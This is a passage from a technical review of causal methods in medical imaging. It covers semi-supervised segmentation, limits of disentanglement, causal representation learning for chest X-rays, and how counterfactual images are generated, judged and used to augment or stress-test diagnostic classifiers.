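SDNet's results seem to conflict with Castro and colleagues' argument that unlabelled scans shouldn't fundamentally improve segmentation. Segmentation is a causal task, so the distribution of images, P(X), should carry no information about P(Y | X), the rule that links images to labels. The argument also depends on the assumption that unlabelled images can help only by providing information about P(X).

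*Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, includes this reasoning among its impossibility results. However, Castro and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled data may make an imperfect model more stable by regularising it, and may reduce the number of labels it needs.

This allowance largely reconciles the two papers. With all the labels, the four methods scored between 83% and 85%, so the unlabelled scans did not raise the best achievable score. They helped when labels were scarce, as regularisation would. But this is weak evidence for the causal argument, because unlabelled data would also stop helping in an anticausal task once labels were plentiful. A better test would label the same photographs of skin lesions in two ways, with biopsy results and with dermatologists' visual diagnoses, and compare how much unlabelled photographs help in each case.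 Castro and colleagues call for experiments on both kinds of task.

Two further explanations are plausible, but they are interpretation, and neither paper tests them. One is that the discriminator adds information that P(X) alone doesn't contain. Real outlines provide information about P(Y), and the three distributions are connected:

P(Y) = Σₓ P(Y | X = x) P(X = x)

Anyone who knows both P(Y) and P(X) can therefore rule out many labelling rules, such as one that would give ordinary hearts impossible shapes. The other explanation is that SDNet's designers built in knowledge about P(Y | X). They assumed that outlines follow regions that also account for the scan's brightness, which is reasonable because radiologists follow visible edges. Unlabelled scans can then help the network learn to find such regions. Under the causal argument, this knowledge can't come from P(X), but a developer can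 still supply it.

More recent results on unlabelled scans are mixed:

- *BoundarySeg* (2025) tested several methods on scans of the heart's left atrium, with four labelled and four unlabelled volumes. Two improved on training with the labels alone by less than three Dice points, and another did worse.
- *Steady Progress Beats Stagnation* (2025) compared methods on breast ultrasound with 64 labelled images. Labels alone gave a Dice score of 59%. The methods that also used unlabelled images ranged from 54% to 69%, and the lowest score belonged to CauSSL, a method inspired by causal ideas.
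- *Semi-Supervised Biomedical Image Segmentation via Diffusion Models and Teacher-Student Co-Training* (2025) nearly matched full supervision on skin lesions with 20% of the labels. The unlabelled images may deserve only part of the credit, since 20% of the labels could have been almost enough.

These results don't settle whether the causal argument is right, but they do show that a developer can't count on unlabelled scans to help.

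Castro and colleagues favour data augmentation, which produces new pairs by altering a labelled image and its outline together. A network can still use unlabelled scans to learn what realistic alterations look like. In *Semi-supervised Task-driven Data Augmentation for Medical Image Segmentation* (2020), ten labelled examples with learned alterations gave about the same accuracy as forty with random alterations.

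### Why data alone can't determine the factors

Disentanglement has a more basic limit. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data can't determine the factors unless the method makes further assumptions. Suppose that z₁ is heart size and z₂ is brightness, and that both are independent standard Gaussians. Now define

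u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians, and a decoder that first converts them back to z₁ and z₂ will produce exactly the same images. But changing u₁ alters both heart size and brightness. No number of images could show which pair is right. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, and shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist.

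Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple images, such as coloured shapes and toy cars. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that more disentangled models needed fewer labels for later tasks. SDNet avoids the impossibility result because it has some outlines drawn by people and because its design restricts what each part can store, so it can separate anatomy from appearance only as well as those restrictions allow.

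The Edinburgh group tested the restrictions in Liu, Thermos and colleagues (2020), *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement*. They removed or replaced parts of SDNet and measured how strongly the anatomy maps and z were correlated, where 0 means no correlation. With 1.5% of the ACDC labels, the results were:

| Version of SDNet | Correlation of maps and z | Dice |
|---|---|---|
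| Original | 0.49 | 62% |
| Without rounding of the maps | 0.44 | 63% |
| Without the losses that keep z Gaussian | 0.64 | 61% |
| With a less restrictive decoder | 0.52 | 75% |

They conclude that there is a "sweet spot" of partial disentanglement. The evidence is weak because the best version was barely more correlated than the original, and the new decoder may have helped for other reasons. Removing the rounding did not reduce accuracy, but it spread the heart's structures across several maps, which made them harder to interpret. With all the labels, every version performed about equally well.

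They also found that z held almost no information about the image in every version, probably because the ACDC scans all look much alike. SDNet's advantage on this dataset therefore probably did not come from storing appearance in z. The original design scored 62% in their tests, compared with 73% in 2019 with the same share of labels. That 11-point gap is bigger than the six points that the reconstruction loss had added.

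### Causal representation learning

Causal representation learning aims to recover the factors behind the data and the causal links between them, or at least the factors that stay stable when conditions change. As in disentanglement, observational data alone can't determine the factors, and it can't determine the links either. Researchers therefore use extra information, such as which group each image came from.

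Rasal, Kori and Glocker (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning with Observational Grouping for CXR Classification*, do this for chest X-rays. They group images by the patient's sex or race, or by the direction of the X-ray beam. During training, they pull together the representations of images that have the same diagnosis but come from different groups, while another term keeps the representations from all collapsing to a single point. Their causal assumption is that belonging to a group changes only some of the hidden factors, so whatever the groups share should be the disease.

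The benefit depended on the disease. When a standard network was trained on one American collection, MIMIC, and tested on another, CheXpert, its AUC for enlarged hearts was 0.857, and grouping by sex raised it to 0.912. For fluid around the lungs, grouping raised the AUC only from 0.941 to 0.943. The gain for enlarged hearts was about as large when the networks were tested on MIMIC itself, from 0.873 to 0.924, so it wasn't specific to new hospitals. The new training procedure also draws equally from each diagnosis and group, which could account for some of the improvement.

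Rasal and colleagues report that networks trained from different random starting points learned almost identical representations, with correlations of about 0.99. They take this as support for the theory that their method identifies the shared factors. The agreement shows that the result is stable, but a method that made the same mistake every time would score just as well.

Checking whether the factors are correct requires a system whose true causes are known. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a tunnel with a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Apart from noise, five settings determine the images, and an ordinary network trained on their true values could read all five from an image. The researchers tested three representative causal methods, and none recovered the settings consistently.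 One method's average correlation with the true factors was 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones, apparently because it couldn't handle the noise.

Gamella and colleagues expect methods that fail on such a simple system to fail on more complex ones. They did not test the grouping method for chest X-rays, which has the advantage of using disease labels. But researchers can't run the same check on patients, because they don't know the true values of all the factors behind a real scan.

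## Counterfactual images: how they are made and whether they help

Nobody can observe what a patient's scan would have looked like without her disease, but a generative model can produce an image of it. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) point out that medical imaging papers use "counterfactual" in two senses. An image counterfactual is any edited image that keeps the patient's identity, such as a chest X-ray with a lesion added. A causal counterfactual is the image that the equations of a structural causal model (SCM) produce for the same patient when one variable takes a different value.

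Simple editing and causal modelling can produce different images whenever variables affect one another. Suppose a researcher has the brain scan of a healthy 60-year-old woman and wants to see how it would look at 85. A simple editor would age the brain and keep her diagnosis the same. A causal model built on the Alzheimer's graph would also recompute the diagnosis, because age affects the disease, and might return a brain with Alzheimer's. If the researcher removed the disease from an ill woman's scan, the causal model would leave her age unchanged, while a model based only on the correlation between age and disease might also make her younger.

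### Abduction, action and prediction

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) presents SCMs whose mechanisms are neural networks. They follow Pearl's three steps: abduction recovers the patient's own noise terms, action sets one variable to a new value, and prediction recomputes everything downstream of it.

Abduction is the hard step. For a single number such as brain volume, Pawlowski and colleagues use a normalising flow, a function that also runs backwards and so recovers the noise exactly. Flows are expensive for whole images, so they split an image's noise into two parts. A short code, z, describes the overall structure, and an encoder network estimates it. A second term, u, has one value per pixel and holds whatever z misses. The decoder predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each pixel:

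x = μ(z, causes) + σ(z, causes) × u

Once the encoder has estimated z, abduction only has to solve this for u. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the real images:

log P(x | causes) ≥ E[log P(x | z, causes)] − KL

The expected value is higher when the decoder can rebuild the scan from the codes, and the KL term keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian, as in SDNet.

If σ is a constant, u drops out of the calculation and the counterfactual pixel is

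x̃ = x + [μ(z, new causes) − μ(z, old causes)]

Suppose one pixel in an Alzheimer's patient's scan has a brightness of 0.62. The decoder predicts 0.60 for her with the disease and 0.52 without it, so the new value is 0.62 + (0.52 − 0.60) = 0.54. An ordinary conditional generator would output 0.52 and lose the extra 0.02 specific to this scan. Losing these small remainders across a whole image makes it blurry. But the formula also copies anything the decoder failed to learn, so if the disease has a subtle effect that μ doesn't capture, the "healthy" scan will still show it.

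The method assumes that the causal graph is correct, that there are no hidden confounders and that the noise can be recovered from the data. A hidden confounder could easily make the counterfactual image wrong. In the example of two hospitals with different scanners, a model that left out the hospital and the scanner would learn that Alzheimer's makes a scan look like a 3T image. Removing the disease would then also make the scan look as if it came from a different scanner.

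Even these assumptions don't fully determine a counterfactual. Suppose x is a single measurement and n is standard Gaussian noise. In a plain model, x := n for everybody. In a sign-flipping model, x := n for healthy people and x := −n for ill people. Both models produce the same distribution of measurements in both groups, so even a randomised trial could not distinguish them. But for a healthy patient with x = 1, the plain model predicts that her measurement would still have been 1 had she been ill, while the sign-flipping model predicts −1. Choosing between the models requires a further assumption about how x depends on n, such as that x always increases with n.

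### Judging an image without the true answer

With no true counterfactual to compare against, researchers check properties that a good one should have. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, a comparison that CHAI partly funded, use four:

- Composition: if nobody intervenes, the model should return the original image.
- Effectiveness: a separate classifier should find the intended change in the new image.
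- Realism: the generated images as a group should resemble real ones.
- Minimality: the image should change no more than the intervention requires.

They compared three kinds of generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is the encoder and decoder described above, and a hierarchical VAE has several layers of codes instead of one. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns by trying to fool a discriminator, like the one in SDNet. On brain MRI from ADNI, where the image's direct causes were brain volume, the volume of the fluid-filled ventricles and the position of the slice, the results were:

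| Measure | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition: pixel error (lower is better) | 18.9 | 3.4 | 24.3 |
| Effectiveness: error in brain volume after changing it (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Effectiveness: error in ventricle volume after changing it (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Effectiveness: F1 score for slice position after changing it (higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
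| Realism: distance from real images (lower is better) | 278 | 75 | 114 |
| Minimality: divergence score (lower is better) | 0.352 | 0.347 | 0.353 |

The hierarchical VAE did best on everything except slice position, although the minimality scores are too close to mean much. It failed on photographs of faces at 256 × 256 pixels. On smaller photographs, it did not make the requested changes until Melistas and colleagues added a training stage in which classifiers penalised it for leaving them out. They think this stage stopped working at the larger size.

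The measures are only useful in combination. A model that returned its input unchanged would score perfectly on composition, and its images would look real. DiffSCM, an earlier method from Tsaftaris's group, came close to this in a test on handwritten digits in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025). It recovered the original image after an edit better than the other methods did, but a classifier recognised the intended digit in only 17% of its edited images, so there was often little change to reverse.

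The effectiveness score depends on the classifier used to measure it, which may itself rely on shortcuts. None of the four measures tests the causal graph. Effectiveness checks whether the image matches the values the graph produced, so a model with a wrong graph can still score well.

### Newer methods

Much recent work uses diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Rasal and colleagues run this process backwards to turn a scan into noise, which serves as abduction, and then forwards again with the changed causes. Diffusion models tend to ignore the causes they receive, so researchers exaggerate their influence with a method called guidance:

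ε̂ = ε(∅) + ω × [ε(causes) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(causes) is the network's estimate of the noise when given the causes, ε(∅) is its estimate without them, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. Raising ω from 1, which means no guidance, to 4.5 increased the share of digits with the intended class from 96.3% to almost 100%, but the error after reversing the edit also rose by two thirds. Adding a code for the image's overall content, which stays fixed throughout generation, helped preserve identity. When Rasal and colleagues added or removed glasses in photographs of faces, the code reduced a measure of unwanted change from 0.171 to 0.096, but also lowered the F1 score for the glasses from 99.1% to 96.9%. They acknowledge that this code isn't uniquely determined, so equally good models could produce different counterfactuals.

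Another side effect of guidance is that it exaggerates every cause, not only the one that changed. In one mammogram, changing the breast density also added circular skin markers. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, therefore give one weight to the attributes that the intervention should affect and another to the rest. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, ordinary guidance raised a classifier's AUC by 10.7 points out of 100 for attributes that should have stayed the same. Separate weights cut the increase to 0.6 points. The causal graph determines which attributes go in which group, but in this test they assumed that sex, race and disease were independent, so the graph had no arrows between them and the method only had to keep the other attributes unchanged.

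Changing one organ is harder than changing a patient-wide attribute such as sex. In *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis*, Xia, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) wanted to specify the area of a lung, the heart or the plaque in an artery. Earlier methods trained the generator against a network that estimates the area directly from the image, but that network can rely on cues such as overall brightness. Xia and colleagues instead used a segmentation network to outline the structure and calculated the area from the outline. When they changed the area of the left lung, the average error was 16.1% without either kind of training, 13.4% with the direct estimate and 10.0% with the area calculated from the outline. The X-rays measured 224 × 224 pixels, so a hierarchical VAE can work at close to the image size at which it failed on faces.

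The direct estimate caused more error in coronary arteries. Changing soft plaque should leave the area of the artery's channel the same, but the error in that area rose from 5.8 to 12.6 mm² when the direct estimate guided the change, compared with 6.3 mm² when outlines did. *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis* (Xia, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) then divided the artery into three regions so that a user could choose where the change occurs. This reduced the error for the channel in the far region from 66.8 with direct estimates to 19.4, but barely reduced it for hard plaque in the near region (7.9 to 7.8).

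Both coronary models treat plaque and the channel as independent. Plaque can narrow an artery, so a causal counterfactual with more plaque should often have a narrower channel. These models leave the channel unchanged, so they edit images precisely but do not yet model how the disease progresses.

Hospitals rarely have enough labelled scans to train such generators from scratch. Xing, Rasal and colleagues, from the drug company GSK and Imperial, adapt a generator already trained on one collection to a new one (*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, 2026). Using 5% of the new collection, their method, RadCF, changed the direction of the X-ray beam in 99.3% of images, compared with 68.4% for training from scratch.

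Disease is still difficult to edit. When Xing and colleagues added or removed fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), a classifier found the intended result in 65.9% of RadCF's images. The figure was 99.1% for a hierarchical VAE, but its images were much less realistic and preserved the patient's apparent sex in only 77.1% of cases, compared with 96.8% for RadCF.

### Do the images make better classifiers?

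Xing and colleagues accept that real clinical data probably violate the assumption of no hidden confounders, but argue that counterfactual images may still be useful. One way to test this is to add the images to a classifier's training data.

Sanchez and colleagues did this for the Alzheimer's classifier that raised so many false alarms in the oldest patients, reproducing results from a 2022 study led by Tian Xia. They generated brain scans of the same patients at different ages while keeping the diagnosis fixed, so the classifier could learn to tell ageing from disease. Among patients aged 80 to 90, precision rose from 75.5% to 84.2%, while recall, the share of true cases caught, fell from 97.1% to 95.7%. That means about 18 false alarms instead of 32 for every 100 patients with Alzheimer's, and about four missed cases instead of three.

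That trade-off is worthwhile for most purposes. In patients in their seventies, both precision and recall rose by about two points. But Sanchez and colleagues compare the result only with a classifier trained on the original scans, and simply giving more weight to healthy older patients might have achieved some of the same improvement.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a more informative comparison, because they varied how much causal knowledge the generator had. They took chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection and selected training images so that sex and pleural effusion were correlated. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. They then generated one synthetic image for each real one, with the correlation reversed, and trained a classifier on both. The generator worked in one of three ways:

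- Fixed conditioning changes the chosen variable and holds the others at their original values.
- Undirected conditioning also updates the variables that correlate with it, in either direction.
- Causal conditioning updates only the variables downstream of it in the graph.

Their graph had arrows from age to effusion, from age to lung volume and from effusion to lung volume. They tested 21 combinations of bias level and share of labelled images. For each kind of conditioning they either edited real X-rays or generated new ones that belonged to no actual patient. The average AUCs on unbiased test images were:

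| Training data | Edited real X-rays | Entirely new X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed conditioning | 0.798 | 0.807 |
| Undirected conditioning | 0.815 | 0.822 |
| Causal conditioning | 0.817 | 0.823 |

Without any synthetic images, the average was 0.789. Causal counterfactuals added 0.028, about 0.001 more than undirected ones, so knowing which variables are related helped, but knowing the direction of the arrows added little. Entirely new X-rays did slightly better on average than edited ones, so keeping the patient's identity, the purpose of abduction, wasn't necessary here. Edited images tended to do better when most labels were available, and new ones when labels were scarce, probably because editing a small set of labelled images produces little variety.

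Much of the graph's benefit also seems to come from handling missing labels. The three kinds of conditioning performed about equally well when every image was labelled. With fewer labels, the generator could use known relationships to fill in the missing values, and fixed conditioning did worse than the others. No method helped much on the most extreme dataset, in which every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion. Causal counterfactuals raised the AUC there only from 0.503 to 0.527. The generator's training data included no men with effusions, so it could not learn which features came from the disease and which from the patient's sex.

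This experiment may understate the value of causal direction, because sex had no arrows to the other variables in the graph. Direction mattered more for fairness between age groups. Ibrahim and colleagues trained classifiers on CheXpert with 10% of the labels, tested them on MIMIC and measured the gap in AUC between the best and worst age groups. The gap was 0.087 without synthetic images, 0.077 with undirected counterfactuals, 0.067 with causal ones and 0.062 with fixed ones. Undirected conditioning tends to make a patient younger when it removes an effusion, so it strengthens the link between age and disease in the training data. Causal conditioning avoids this, but so does holding age fixed, which requires no graph. The causal counterfactuals had the highest overall AUC on MIMIC, at 0.897, but the fixed ones reached 0.891.

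A wrong graph can remove the advantage of causal conditioning. Ibrahim and colleagues generated coloured digits in which stroke thickness affected intensity, and intensity affected colour. With the correct graph, causal conditioning was always the best method or statistically tied with the best. When they reversed the arrows in the model but not in the data, it did about as badly as the worse of the other two methods for every intervention. Reversing every arrow is an extreme error, but a hospital couldn't detect a smaller one by comparing generated images with the true counterfactuals, as researchers can with digits. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers who are unsure of the graph may do better with fixed or undirected conditioning.

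### Stress-testing a classifier

Counterfactual images can also test a classifier that has already been trained. Researchers change something that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, such as the scanner, and see whether the prediction changes. According to the CHAI Hub's *Research flagships*, Edinburgh, Imperial, King's College London and Canon Medical are working on this together, and better checks for bias are especially important when choosing patients for clinical trials.

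Xing and colleagues showed how a stress test can reveal a shortcut. They trained ten classifiers to detect pleural effusion, each on data where effusion was more strongly correlated with the direction of the X-ray beam than in the last. Such a correlation could easily arise in hospitals, because very ill patients often can't stand and have their X-ray taken lying down, from the front. They then used RadCF to change the apparent direction in each test image. This changed 11% of predictions for the classifier trained on unbiased data, rising to 47% for the one trained on the most biased data. The classifiers' AUCs on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would not have made the problem obvious.

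The individual percentages are less reliable than the trend. In a separate test, RadCF changed the direction of the beam, and a classifier used to check the edited images detected the original effusion status in only 72.6% of them. Some of the mismatches are errors by that classifier, but the edits may also disturb the signs of disease, in which case a classifier would be right to change its prediction. Any such disturbance should affect all ten classifiers similarly, so it is unlikely to explain the steady rise.

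The same edits can help repair the classifier. Xing and colleagues added X-rays with the direction reversed to the training data. Under the strongest bias, reversing the direction then changed only 11.5% of predictions, compared with 59.3% for a classifier trained without the added images. Duplicating the under-represented combinations of direction and disease did not keep the rate near its unbiased level. This is stronger evidence for counterfactual images than the Alzheimer's result, because it compares them with a simpler alternative. It still doesn't show that a full causal model is necessary, since the edits changed only the direction of the beam.

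In the CHAI-supported paper *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues object to using a generator at all, because it explains one opaque model with another. Their method starts with a brain scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as showing a tumour. It identifies the smallest set of pixels in the tumour scan that is enough to produce the tumour label, then shifts a small patch of the healthy scan towards those pixel values, enlarging the patch if necessary, until the classifier's label changes.

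Kelly and colleagues tested this method on 560 brain images and 277 photographs of skin lesions. They report that its altered images changed the classifier's predictions while staying closer to the originals than those made by generative methods. "Causal" here refers to the pixels that cause the classifier's output, and the method needs no graph of the disease or the scanner. The alteration doesn't have to look like a real tumour. If brightening a small patch of healthy tissue produces a diagnosis of cancer, the developer has found a fault in the classifier. But the method can't show how the classifier would respond to the same patient on a different scanner. That requires a model of how the scanner affects the image.
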